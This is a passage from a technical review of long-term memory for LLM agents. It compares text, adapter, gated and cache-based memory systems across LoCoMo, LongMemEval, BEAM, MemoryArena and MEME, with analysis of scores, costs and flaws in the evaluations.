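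An agent with only the original transcripts and a search tool therefore scored 86.04%, still slightly above full context. Writing the notes cost $118.85 for LoCoMo's ten conversations, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The notes led to 45 more correct answers, or about $2.64 each, though the cost per answer would fall if the notes were used for more questions. The whole LoCoMo run cost $229.73 for SOMEM and $6.75 for Mem0. Discounts for cached input would reduce SOMEM's cost to about $96.

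### Other tests put the systems in a different order

*Memory in the LLM Era* reimplements 12 published systems in one framework, and only then combines their best parts into a new system. This makes its comparison more independent than the one in *LycheeMemory V2*, which tests many of the same systems against its own. All scores below are for LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, and the scores within each column share one reader and one judge.

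| System | SOMEM's makers: GPT-6 Luna, judged by GPT-4o mini | LycheeMemory's makers: GPT-4.1 mini, judged by GPT-4o mini | *Memory in the LLM Era*: Qwen3.5 27B, judged by GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.22% | 84.80% | – |
| Zep | – | – | 80.81% |
| MemOS | – | 80.84% | 79.97% |
| Mem0 | 80.32% | 62.92% | 71.56% |
| LightMem | 77.99% | 72.79% | 71.82% |
| A-Mem | 60.06% | 68.83% | 51.56% |
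| MemoryOS | 56.23% | 67.60% | 73.05% |

Mem0 was the best of the last four systems in one test and the worst in another, while MemoryOS went from worst to best. Using the same reader model is therefore not enough to settle a ranking. Some designs may depend more than others on the model that writes the memory, and each team also had to configure its rivals' software, as in the dispute between Mem0 and Zep. Claims that one of these systems is better than another need support from more than one test.

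Full context beat every system in the table in both tests that included it. *Memory in the LLM Era* has no full-context baseline, so it doesn't show whether Zep or MemOS would have beaten full context. Consistent with the SOMEM experiment, the paper concludes that a memory should keep the raw dialogue, because systems that stored only extracted relationships tended to lose information.

### Why full context does worse on longer histories

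A LongMemEval-S history is about seven times as long as a LoCoMo conversation, and most of it is irrelevant to the question. With all three readers, full context scored far lower on LongMemEval-S than on LoCoMo, while LycheeMemory's scores fell only slightly or rose. GPT-4o mini was the judge throughout.

| Reader | Full context: LoCoMo | Full context: LongMemEval-S | Memory system: LoCoMo | Memory system: LongMemEval-S |
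|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.22% | 65.80% | 88.96% (SOMEM) | 76.50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.80% | 66.20% | 89.22% (LycheeMemory) | 92.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.43% | 45.60% | 78.90% (LycheeMemory) | 78.80% |

GPT-4o gained 26 points on LongMemEval when it read only the sessions with the evidence, so length explains a large part of the drop. Length can't explain all of it, because the two benchmarks use different questions.

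Accuracy also depended on the type of question. GPT-6 Luna could still find individual facts in 115,000 tokens. It correctly answered at least 90% of questions about what someone had said or about a changed fact, but only 51% of those that combined several sessions and 42% of those about time. For the last two types, it had to collect scattered evidence and calculate from it without reasoning first. A model that does reason first might do better with the full history, but neither team tested this.

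BEAM-100K is about as long as LongMemEval-S, yet full context came second on BEAM-100K, only 3 points behind SOMEM. Full context scored highest on extracting information and on summarising. A memory system has an advantage when the answer is in a small part of the history, which isn't the case for a summary of the whole conversation.

### The highest published scores

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo. The system keeps a timeline of events, a graph that links people and projects to those events, and a set of curated notes at three levels of detail. Three agents search these stores at the same time, and the system merges their answers. Each answer may cite only items that an agent opened, which ensures that the cited items exist. A model can still misread those items, so Zhu and Wu's claim that this rule excludes fabrication is too strong.

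LycheeMemory collects messages until the topic changes, then has a model turn the whole segment into short records with names and dates filled in. It also keeps the original turns. When a question arrives, the model plans several searches in one call, and the program runs them and combines the results.

The table gives the best scores that each system's own makers have published.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Reader | Judge |
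|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero Memory | 93.60% | 95.60% | Claude Sonnet 5 for LoCoMo, GPT-5.5 for LongMemEval | Not named |
| SOMEM | 93.25% | 90.20% | Qwen 3.8 Flash for LoCoMo, DeepSeek V4 Flash for LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o mini |
| LycheeMemory V2 | 89.22% | 92.20% | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Letta's file search | 74.0% | – | GPT-4o mini | Not named |

Agent Zero's scores come from single runs, and Zhu and Wu copied their rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports. They claim a new record on LongMemEval, but their lead over Mastra's reported 94.87% is fewer than four questions. They don't specify which length of LongMemEval they used or give a full-context baseline. LycheeMemory's lower score of 92.20% is better evidence for a memory design because the same reader model scored 66.20% with the full history.

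Penfield Labs calculated that errors in LoCoMo's answer key limit a perfect system to 1,441 correct questions, or about 93.6%, and the best systems have reached that ceiling. Agent Zero's score of 93.57% is also exactly 1,441 questions, but they are unlikely to be the same ones. Agent Zero probably made some mistakes, while its judge accepted other answers that were wrong or that repeated errors in the key.

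Mem0 lists an even higher LoCoMo score of 96.1% for ZeroMemory, which it marks as claimed. At that score, about 1,480 answers would be marked correct, at least 39 of them on questions whose reference answer is wrong. Score differences at this level no longer show which system has the better memory.

### Memory design, reader and effort

SOMEM's experiments make it possible to change one part of a system at a time. GPT-4o mini judged all of the scores below.

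| What changed | What stayed the same | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Memory system | GPT-6 Luna as writer and reader, LoCoMo | 56.2–89.0% |
| Model that wrote SOMEM's notes (three) | Qwen 3.8 Flash as reader, LoCoMo | 90.1–93.3% |
| Reader (four) | SOMEM notes by GPT-5.6 Luna, LoCoMo | 92.3–93.3% |
| Reasoning effort | SOMEM with GPT-6.1 Sol, 100 LoCoMo questions | 92–95% |
| Reasoning effort | SOMEM with GPT-6.1 Sol, 200 BEAM-100K questions | 64.0–70.4% |

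Memory design made by far the largest difference, partly because the readers in this test were all capable and scored near the ceiling. With weaker models, the choice of reader matters more. LycheeMemory scored 10 points lower on LoCoMo and 13 lower on LongMemEval-S when it used GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4.1 mini to both write and read memories. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, moving from Qwen3.5 9B to the 27B version raised MemGPT's LoCoMo score by 14 points and Mem0's by 9, but Zep's by only 3. A good design can also make up for a smaller model, as Zep with the 9B model (77.84%) outscored Mem0 with the 27B one (71.56%).

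Zhu and Wu conclude that the quality of Agent Zero's answers depends on the memory and not on the model, because eight models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval. But the LongMemEval results don't include GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model in their LoCoMo test. It scored 81.10% on LoCoMo, more than 12 points below Claude Sonnet 5 with the same memory.

Third, scores depend on how much work the agent does after it receives the question. The SOMEM paper compares ways of searching the same LoCoMo conversations, with GPT-5.6 Luna answering 100 questions. A single keyword search gave 64% accuracy and a single embedding search gave 52%. Reading the whole conversation gave 89%, and SOMEM, which could search repeatedly and use its notes, scored 94%.

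Letta found in August 2025 that repeated searching works well even without notes. Mem0 had published a LoCoMo score for MemGPT, and Letta, whose team created MemGPT, couldn't work out how Mem0 had obtained it. Letta then ran a simple test. It put the LoCoMo conversations in files and gave a GPT-4o mini agent a text search and an embedding search. The agent had to start with the embedding search, but it chose its own search terms and decided when to stop. For example, to find out how a speaker named Calvin stays motivated after setbacks, it could search for "Calvin motivation setbacks".

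Letta's agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its best version. The LycheeMemory paper reports that the same reader model, GPT-4o mini, scored 49.68% with a single search and 76.43% with the full context. If the judges were similarly strict, Letta's agent did almost as well by searching the files as GPT-4o mini did by reading everything.

Searching repeatedly doesn't always save tokens, however. On the 100 LoCoMo questions used to test effort, GPT-6 Luna processed about 77,000 tokens per question across all its calls, nearly five times the length of the conversation. For histories this short, reading the whole text would use fewer tokens. Searching saves tokens only when the history is much longer than the material the agent has to read to find an answer.

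Extra reasoning also helped more on longer histories. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6 points higher on BEAM-100K at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, while using 2.7 times as many tokens. On LoCoMo, it gained 2 points, or two questions out of 100.

### Histories of a million tokens and more

BEAM has versions with up to 10 million tokens. On the 1-million-token version, SOMEM with GPT-6.1 Sol passed 69.29% of the questions when GPT-4o mini judged the answers and 84.14% when GPT-6 Sol did. A pass means earning at least half the points on a question. The gap of about 15 percentage points between judges is larger than most differences between memory systems. SOMEM's makers tested no other system at this length.

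*Memory in the LLM Era* reports a more controlled test of length, which varied the LongMemEval histories from half to twice their usual size. Nearly every system's F1 score fell steadily as the histories grew. Systems also found evidence less reliably when it came early in the history, which is a problem when an agent must follow an instruction that a user gave months ago.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researcher as the original LongMemEval, has the longest histories so far. They are records of agents working on websites, such as an online shop's administration pages, rather than conversations. The small version has 100 records totalling 25 million tokens. The medium version has about 500 totalling 115 million tokens, over 100 times what GPT-6 Astra can take in. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know: where things are on a page,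 what happens after an action, how to do a common task, which problems keep recurring, and which assumptions are wrong on that site.

The memory system receives all the records, then a question, and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. Qwen3.5 9B always writes the final answer. A program marks the structured answers and an LLM judge marks the rest.

| Memory | Small | Medium | Time per question |
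|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | – |
| Best ordinary retrieval | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-R, the researchers' retrieval system | 58.6% | 57.0% | about 26 seconds |
| Codex, searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | about 180 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-C, Codex with added guidance | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 seconds |

AgentRunbook-C averaged 72.5% over both versions, while the best ordinary retrieval method averaged 48.5%. AgentRunbook-C stores the records as files without summarising them. It gives Codex instructions for gathering evidence, an overview of the files and a small script for inspecting them. Codex scored 69.3% even without this help.

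The 24-point gap reflects differences in models and running time as well as the use of files. Codex used GPT-5.4 mini at its highest reasoning effort, while the retrieval systems had only the smaller Qwen3.5 9B to help them search. Codex also took hundreds of times longer. A two-minute pause before every reply would annoy someone using a travel assistant, but it would be acceptable for an agent working overnight.

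Still, Codex's score fell by only about 1 point when the history became more than four times as long. The questions need evidence from 1.4 records on average and never more than five, so the agent could succeed by finding a few relevant files. When Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the records that contained the answers, it answered 89.7% of the questions correctly, not counting those with a false premise, so finding the right records was part of the difficulty. Some of the evidence is in screenshots, so this is not purely a test of text.

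### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Answering a question about the past is easier than using the past to complete a task. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks, each of which runs over several sessions. In a shopping task, an agent might buy a television in one session and choose a stand that fits it in a later one. In a travel task, it plans a trip for one person and then adds five to eight others, who may make requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. Other tasks are web searches that add one condition at a time, or proofs from research papers in which later steps use earlier results.

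He et al. found that agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo did poorly on these tasks. The later tests in *Memory in the LLM Era* covered 11 memory systems, including two versions of Mem0, and used Qwen3.5 9B by default.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Success rate, worst to best memory |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 0% for all |
| Group travel | 270 | 0% for all |
| Web search | 221 | 1.4–5.4% |
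| Mathematics | 40 | 7.5–20% |
| Physics | 20 | 10–45% |

Zep had the highest average, 12.45%, but mostly because it solved nine of the 20 physics problems. The average gives those 20 problems as much weight as the 270 travel tasks.

These results are less damaging to text memory than they look. A model with 9 billion parameters may be unable to plan a trip for nine people even with a perfect record of their wishes, and the study did not test this by giving the model such a record. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports a similar result with Qwen3 8B. Every memory it tested scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on the travel tasks, even with partial credit, so the tasks couldn't distinguish good memories from bad ones with so small a model. Results here are also no easier to compare across papers than those on LoCoMo. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) excludes the published scores of one rival, DeMem,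 from its baselines because they come from a different model and set-up.

### When one changed fact affects another

LongMemEval tests whether a system records that a user has moved. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) adds Cascade questions, which test whether the system can also infer what else the move changes. For example, the travel assistant's user says in March that she flies from Lisbon, but that the assistant should book from Porto's airport if she ever moves to Porto. In June, she says she has moved there. The assistant should now use Porto's airport, although she never repeated the instruction.

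In the other new kind, Absence, the user gives no rule for what happens next. If she said in March that the taxi to the airport takes 20 minutes, the correct answer after the move is that the assistant no longer knows how long the ride takes.

The benchmark has 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens each and 694 questions. A system gets credit for a Cascade or Absence question only if it also answered correctly before the change. Six text-memory systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which also answered the questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The systems averaged 3% on Cascade questions and 1% on Absence questions, compared with 62% on questions that ask for an exact detail.

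Most systems had stored both the rule and the change. Some failed to retrieve the change, while others retrieved it but still gave the old answer. Even when given the full history, GPT-4.1 mini scored 3% on Cascade and 4% on Absence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% and 35%. Much of the failure therefore comes from the model's reasoning rather than the memory.

The best results came from changing the model that writes the memory. Jung and colleagues tried this on 20 of the histories, with Claude Sonnet 4 answering the questions.

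| Memory | Writer | Cascade | Absence | Exact recall | Cost per history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 70% | $0.14 |
| Mem0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 0% | 95% | $6.04 |
| One Markdown file | GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 7% | 95% | $0.07 |
| One Markdown file | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 59% | 60% | $4.54 |

With the Markdown file, Opus recorded which facts depended on which. When a fact changed, Opus found the facts that depended on it and rewrote them immediately, so the later question needed only a simple search. In the travel example, the file would name Porto's airport before the user asked for a flight. Opus couldn't do this in Mem0 because the extraction step removed the "if" from the user's instruction, much as it can remove the "never" from her rule about mornings.

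The rewriting cost about 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini, and it made the memory worse in other ways. Exact recall fell from 95% to 60%, and accuracy on questions about the full sequence of a fact's past values fell from 70% to 20%. Keeping the original messages alongside the file, as SOMEM does, might prevent those losses, but Jung and colleagues did not test this.

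## Memory in weights and activations, tested against text

A model with text memory has to reread part of a user's history for every question. Weight and latent memories process that history once and store the result as numbers, so later prompts can be much shorter. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that weight memory recalled recent facts better than several text memories did, but recalled older facts less well than text retrieval.

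### An adapter trained to answer without the history

Fang and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for each user. Two versions of the same model take part in the training. The teacher is the original model with the user's memories in its prompt. The student is the model with the adapter and no memories in its prompt. After each session, the system goes through four steps:

1. The model extracts the session's facts as dated sentences, as many text memories do.
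2. It writes questions and answers about each fact. Some ask for the fact in different words, some state it wrongly and call for a correction, and some ask about things the user never mentioned and call for a refusal.
3. The student answers a question. At each point in that answer, the teacher computes how likely it would be to choose each possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the adapter to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

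In symbols, training minimises

*L* = E[ Σᵢ KL( *T*(· | *q*, *M*ₜ, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ *S*(· | *q*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁) ) ]

*T* and *S* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each possible next token. Both models receive the question *q* and the student's answer so far, but only the teacher receives the memories *M*ₜ. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and E averages over questions and the student's sampled answers.

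Because the student writes the answers, training corrects the student's own mistakes. In an early test on a single session, a student trained on its own answers scored 61%. One trained on the teacher's answers scored 47% and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. Errors built up from session to session when the team used the previous session's student as the next teacher.

In the travel example, the teacher would have "Lives in Lisbon" in its context in March and give "Lisbon" a high probability when asked for the user's city. Training would teach the student to do the same without the sentence, and training after the June session would teach it "Porto". The flight rule is more likely to be lost. If the extracted sentence says that she prefers afternoon flights, the word "never" is missing from the teacher's context, so the student can't learn it or anything else that extraction drops.

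### Results on recent facts

The main test used HaluMem, a benchmark in which each user has more than 100 sessions and about a million tokens of dialogue. Fang and colleagues used data from eight users and asked 1,438 questions, each right after the session that first made it answerable. Qwen3.5 9B extracted the facts, wrote the training questions and answered the test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, with no partial credit.

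| What Qwen3.5 9B answered from | All questions | Single facts | Changed facts | Nothing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained as above | 59.9% | 54.3% | 29.8% | 81.7% |
| Extracted facts, as many as fit in the prompt | 51.9% | 50.2% | 18.1% | 70.5% |
| Original dialogue, as much as fits | 51.3% | 50.5% | 18.1% | 69.3% |
| Five retrieved facts | 47.8% | 33.8% | 26.6% | 89.1% |
| Adapter with ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
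| The benchmark's own list of correct facts | 64.0% | 74.3% | 57.4% | 77.0% |

The adapter beat retrieval for all eight users, by 7.1 to 18.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers did worse than every text memory, which may explain why earlier studies found weight memory disappointing. The size of the adapter mattered much less. In Fang and colleagues' tests with ordinary fine-tuning, making the adapter eight times larger changed accuracy by less than 3 points. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) had noted that earlier work had not established how much an adapter can store.

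The student also outscored a model that, like the teacher, had the extracted facts in its prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest three reasons but did not test them. Practising many versions of a question may average out extraction errors, the student doesn't have to find one fact among hundreds, and it can retain facts that no longer fit in the teacher's prompt.

However, the text memories in this test were weak. By the paper's token counts, retrieval added only about 310 tokens to each prompt, whereas Mem0 supplied 1,764 on LoCoMo. No system in the comparison searched the original dialogue, although this beat searching extracted facts in An's tests, and none let an agent search repeatedly. Unlike the text memories, the adapter was also trained to correct false statements and refuse unanswerable questions, both of which HaluMem tests.

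The lead over text in the prompt also shrank as the model grew.

| Model | Adapter | Extracted facts in the prompt | Five retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 57.4% | 48.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.9% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.6% | 61.4% | 47.4% |

At 27 billion parameters, the adapter scored only 1.2 points higher than putting the same facts in the prompt, probably because larger models are better at finding a fact in a long prompt. If the trend continues, the advantage would disappear in the much larger models that companies use in their products.

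### Older facts and invented answers

Fang and colleagues also asked the questions again after more sessions. Fewer questions remain at the longer intervals because a fact from late in a user's history has few sessions after it. The last column shows results for a hybrid of the adapter and a text store.

| Sessions since the question was first asked | Questions | Adapter | Retrieved facts | Hybrid |
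|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 66.1% |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 56.2% |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4% | 40.1% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6% | 36.5% | 43.3% |

The adapter lost 21 points in the first 20 sessions and fell behind retrieval. If the travel assistant's user talks to it weekly, 20 sessions is less than five months, so a rule she gave in March would be at risk by August. Retrieval declined much more slowly because a search over stored sentences doesn't depend on how old they are. The memories that filled the prompt failed more abruptly, once the relevant session no longer fit in the context window.

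As the adapter's accuracy fell over 80 sessions, the share of answers that the judge marked as invented rose from 33% to 55%, while the share marked as missing information rose only from 7% to 13%. Because the adapter mostly gave wrong answers instead of reporting that it had none, a user would get no warning that the memory had degraded.

The adapter also invented details that no one had ever recorded, such as exact salaries and body weights, and gave different values when asked again later. Asked for her sister's name, the travel assistant might answer "Ana" in one month and "Marta" in the next. A text memory can look through its list and find no entry for a sister, but an adapter has no list to check. (About a fifth of the adapter's "invented" answers to such questions were in fact valid refusals that the judge had marked wrong.)

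The adapter got whatever ability it had to refuse from the practice questions about things the user never mentioned. When the researchers left those questions out of an adapter's ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88% to between 1% and 3%.

Rehearsing old answers during later training slowed the forgetting slightly, but it made the adapter much worse at changed facts. Each rehearsal of "Lisbon" would undo some of what the model had learned about Porto. The researchers built a small benchmark with many changing facts. Text memories scored 31% on those facts, and weight memory scored 8%.

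### Checking the adapter's answers against text

The adapter and the text store often failed on different questions. A system that always picked the right one would score 69.3% on HaluMem. Fang and colleagues tried to predict which to trust from the question or from the model's confidence, but gained at most one point. The model's confidence predicted well whether the history contained an answer to the question, but not whether the adapter's answer was correct.

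They therefore let the adapter answer first and checked the result:

1. The adapter answers the question without any text from the history.
2. The program searches the text store twice, once with the question and once with the adapter's answer.
3. A model judges whether the passages found with the answer support it, conflict with it or do neither.
4. If they support it, the system returns the adapter's answer. Otherwise, the original model writes a new answer from the passages found by both searches, without using the adapter.

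This hybrid scored 66.1% on HaluMem, 6.2 points above the adapter alone and 14.2 points above the best text memory in Fang and colleagues' table, which scored 51.9%. They report the lead over text memory as 18.2 points, but that is roughly the lead over retrieval. The hybrid refused 99.4% of unanswerable questions and stayed ahead of both of its parts at every interval. It got worse, from 76.0% to 66.1%, on one type of question, where the system has to resolve a conflict with what the user said earlier.

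The text store needs careful maintenance for this to work. When the store kept old values next to new ones, about a third of checks found a conflict. After the system merged outdated facts into newer ones, about 1% did.

The hybrid kept only 38% of the adapter's answers and wrote the rest from text, so the adapter supplements the text memory rather than replacing it. It is hard to tell how much the adapter contributes, because searching with a draft answer can find passages that searching with the question misses, and a model without an adapter could also write a draft. Fang and colleagues don't report a comparison with drafts from such a model.

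### The same systems on LoCoMo

Fang and colleagues repeated the test on 1,586 LoCoMo questions, including adversarial ones, with the same reader and judge. They trained one adapter on each whole conversation and asked all the questions at the end.

| What Qwen3.5 9B answered from | Single-hop | Temporal | Multi-hop | Open-domain | Adversarial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 70.2% | 61.3% | 33.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% | 46.9% |
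| All extracted facts | 69.3% | 61.7% | 33.3% | 32.3% | 3.4% | 46.4% |
| Full dialogue | 74.7% | 7.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 39.1% |
| Retrieved facts | 46.1% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 4.7% | 31.3% |
| Adapter with ordinary fine-tuning | 23.7% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 16.9% |
| Hybrid | 69.2% | 57.4% | 28.6% | 21.1% | 73.1% | 60.4% |

The adapter answers about eight more questions correctly than extracted facts, which is effectively a tie. Both score about 59% when the adversarial questions are excluded and the other categories are weighted by their size in the full benchmark.

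The 7.2% score on temporal questions with the full dialogue seems to result from a fault in the set-up. In *LycheeMemory V2*, GPT-4.1 mini answered 79.1% of LoCoMo's temporal questions from the full conversation. A smaller model would do worse, but is unlikely to do that much worse. Perhaps the prompt left out the session dates, which the extracted facts include. When An searched chunks without dates, the score dropped similarly, to 14.0%. The full-dialogue score is probably too low to be a fair baseline.

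The hybrid's gain on LoCoMo comes entirely from refusing adversarial questions. Its accuracy fell in all four categories that the adapter already handles, although Fang and colleagues write that the hybrid doesn't hurt them. Its weighted average on answerable questions is about 56%. This is still a good trade. When An had GPT-4o mini check for an answer before replying, refusals improved less and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 19 points.

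Text memory did no better than the adapter at refusing here, although the model could have looked through the entries. Readable text lets a model notice that a fact is missing, but only if it checks.

### When the cost of writing pays off

Weight memory moves most of the cost from answering questions to building the memory. In the HaluMem test, extracting the facts and writing the training questions took about 150 million tokens. Reading as much of the history as fits took about 240,000 input tokens per question, so the adapter repays its cost after

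150,000,000 / 240,000 ≈ 600 questions

At ten questions a day, that takes two months. It would take about ten times as long if the provider charged a tenth of the regular input price for cached input, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra.

The adapter uses only about 310 fewer tokens per question than retrieval, and building it takes 57 million more input tokens. Fang and colleagues estimate that it breaks even after on the order of 100,000 questions. Their figures imply about 184,000, or 50 years at ten questions a day.

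Even this calculation favors the adapter, because it leaves out training. After each session, the student samples answers to 60 questions in each of 30 rounds, and the teacher scores all 1,800 answers. Answering the whole question set took 1.0 hours of GPU time with the adapter, 0.9 with retrieval and 23.4 with the full dialogue, so using the adapter instead of retrieval would never save enough GPU time to offset the training.

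Fang and colleagues conclude that weight memory best suits knowledge that thousands of users need, such as a common workflow. For one person's history, text retrieval costs less in their figures.

### A fixed-size memory that a gate updates

Training an adapter after every session is slow. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network once, for all users, to produce the adapters. An encoder compresses each session into a fixed-size block of numbers. A gate merges that block with the memory of earlier sessions, and a decoder turns the merged memory into a LoRA adapter. Training the encoder and decoder on 664,128 sessions took about 338 GPU-hours. After that, adding a session needs no further training.

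If *q*ₜ is the new session's block and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the existing memory, the gate computes

*z*ₜ = σ([*h*ₜ₋₁ ; *q*ₜ]*W* + *b*)

*h*ₜ = *z*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *q*ₜ

The square brackets join the two inputs, *W* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If an entry of *z*ₜ is 0.9, the matching entry of the new memory takes 90% of its value from the old memory and 10% from the new session.

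Ideally, the June session would replace the numbers that encode the user's city and leave those for her flight rule unchanged. The gate seems to learn something like this. When a new session concerned the same topic as an older one, 46% of the older session's contribution remained after the update, compared with 82% when the topics differed. But the memory has a fixed size, so every update erases some of what was stored. After five more sessions, about 12% of the original contribution remained from a session that had introduced a new topic.

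RPMem's closest rival is Metis-9B, a version of Qwen3.5 9B with built-in memory matrices that it updates as it reads. Zhao and colleagues compared both with text memories on three multiple-choice benchmarks about users' preferences. Every system except Metis-9B used Qwen3 8B as the reader.

| Memory | PERMA | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval, after 70 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPMem | 85.52% | 40.22% | 72.41% |
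| Metis-9B | 80.20% | 29.64% | 39.07% |
| Full context | 72.54% | 31.10% | 45.00% |
| Passage retrieval | 55.54% | 30.32% | 54.63% |
| Mem0 | 49.82% | 30.02% | 65.19% |
| LightMem | 48.44% | 30.46% | 79.07% |

On PERMA, RPMem scored 12.98 points above full context. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model still follows a preference after unrelated conversation, LightMem beat RPMem after 10 turns (81.30% against 69.81%) and after 70, but RPMem led by 1.29 points, or seven of 540 questions, after 300. In a separate run, LightMem with a second search scored 75.74% and RPMem scored 75.19%.

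RPMem had an advantage over the text memories because Zhao and colleagues trained its gate on each benchmark's own training questions. PERMA has ten simulated users, so for each user they trained a gate on questions about the other nine. This training accounts for much of the result. When they averaged the session blocks instead, the PERMA score was 45.52%. When they added a trained gate to SHINE, another system that turns text into adapters, its average over seven versions of PERMA rose from 29.26% to 85.01%, close to RPMem's 86.53%.

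PERMA is also a doubtful test of recall. With no history, Qwen3 8B chose the right one of eight options 61.53% of the time, which is better than it did with retrieval, Mem0 or LightMem. On three versions of the benchmark with rewritten histories, it scored 70.27% when the prompt included the benchmark's own notes on each user's preferences, while RPMem scored 87.89%. Perfect recall should give the model no more than those notes do, so unless they are incomplete, RPMem's gate must have learned something about how to choose between the options.

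The comparison is fairer when RPMem's gates are trained on PERMA and tested on PersonaMem-v2 without further training. In that setting, RPMem scored 36.25%, about 5 points above full context and 6 above the best text memory system, a much smaller advantage than on PERMA.

The advantage doesn't extend to facts from ordinary conversations. On a version of LoCoMo that Zhao and colleagues label "Gold", RPMem scored 16.99% and Metis-9B 16.81%, compared with 21.97% for passage retrieval and 63.00% for full context. A compressed memory may capture a person's preference for quiet hotels but lose the date of a trip.

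RPMem's clearest strength is its speed. After 64 sessions, it took 0.043 seconds to add another, while Mem0 took 12.6 seconds. On histories of about 32,000 tokens, the reader took 0.055 seconds to process a question with RPMem, 0.253 seconds with retrieved passages and 4.287 seconds with the full history.

RPMem doesn't save disk space, however. It keeps 36.6 MiB per user however long the history is. The text of the 64 sessions takes 0.138 MiB, and would reach the same size only after about 17,000 sessions. Nearly all of RPMem's total is the finished adapter, which the decoder could recreate from a memory of about 0.56 MiB.

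An adapter also affects answers unrelated to the user's history. With RPMem, Qwen3 8B's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 81.70% to 77.89%. The model lost less than 2 points on tests of general knowledge and maths.

### Saved caches and stored activations

A latent memory can be as simple as a saved KV cache. Han and colleagues count such a cache as long-term memory only if the system reuses it in later sessions.

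Kfir and Kfir propose such a system, KV-LTM, which stores each session's original text and cache. To answer a question, it loads a session's cache and appends the question. In theory, this gives exactly the same result as rereading the session, provided the model, the instructions and the token positions haven't changed. If the cache is missing or the model has changed, the system reads the text instead.

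KV-LTM reads each session separately and then combines the results. It would find Lisbon in the March session and Porto in the June one, and a later step would have to use the dates to choose between them. Kfir and Kfir have not yet measured KV-LTM's accuracy.

Storing the cache would take an estimated 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes per user each year, compared with 49 megabytes for the text. That range is for models that need between 31,000 and 328,000 bytes of cache per token. One model that combines two kinds of memory layer needs only about 8,100 bytes per token, which is still roughly 89 gigabytes a year.

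Loading several caches together avoids separate readings but creates another problem, which *EASE-KV* (2026) calls "reuse without recall". If the system encoded two memories separately, the stored numbers may not capture how the memories are related. With text, the model reads "Lives in Lisbon" and "Moved to Porto" in the same prompt and can relate them. *EASE-KV* adjusts how much attention each stored memory receives without changing the cache, which raised accuracy on LongMemEval by 7.2 points.

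MemoryLLM and its successor M+ store hidden states, the intermediate results from each layer of the model, and place them in front of the prompt's hidden states. Yan, Mao and Guo (2026), in *MemDefrag*, found that this design loses accuracy quickly as passages are added, because each stored passage carries information about its original position, which no longer fits once others have joined it. In a simplified version, accuracy collapsed when the memory grew past 2,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models can read as text.

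Yan and colleagues found that one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B still gave the most attention to the right passage 86% of the time. Their system uses that layer to rank the stored passages and keeps only the best few for each question, which in effect adds retrieval to a design that was meant to work without it. After 50 updates, it answered 43.0% of questions about an early passage correctly, compared with 17.4% for MemoryLLM and 17.6% for M+.

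### Latent tokens that turn back into text

*NextMem*'s encoder turns a passage into 15 vectors, computing each one from the passage and the vectors before it. Zhang and colleagues first trained the decoder to repeat a passage from its text. They then replaced the text with vectors, one block at a time, to train the encoder to produce vectors from which the decoder could restore the missing words. On LoCoMo passages, the reconstructed text had an F1 score of 0.96 against the original.

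A model may still struggle to use vectors that preserve the words this well. Zhang and colleagues gave the reader the right passages for each LoCoMo question, so it didn't need to search. It answered 28.7% correctly from NextMem's vectors, 54.1% after the decoder had turned them back into text, and 69.9% from the original text. ICAE, an older system whose 128 vectors are easier for the model to read directly, also scored 54.1%. NextMem's latent memory therefore worked better when converted back into text, but still scored about 16 points lower than the original text.

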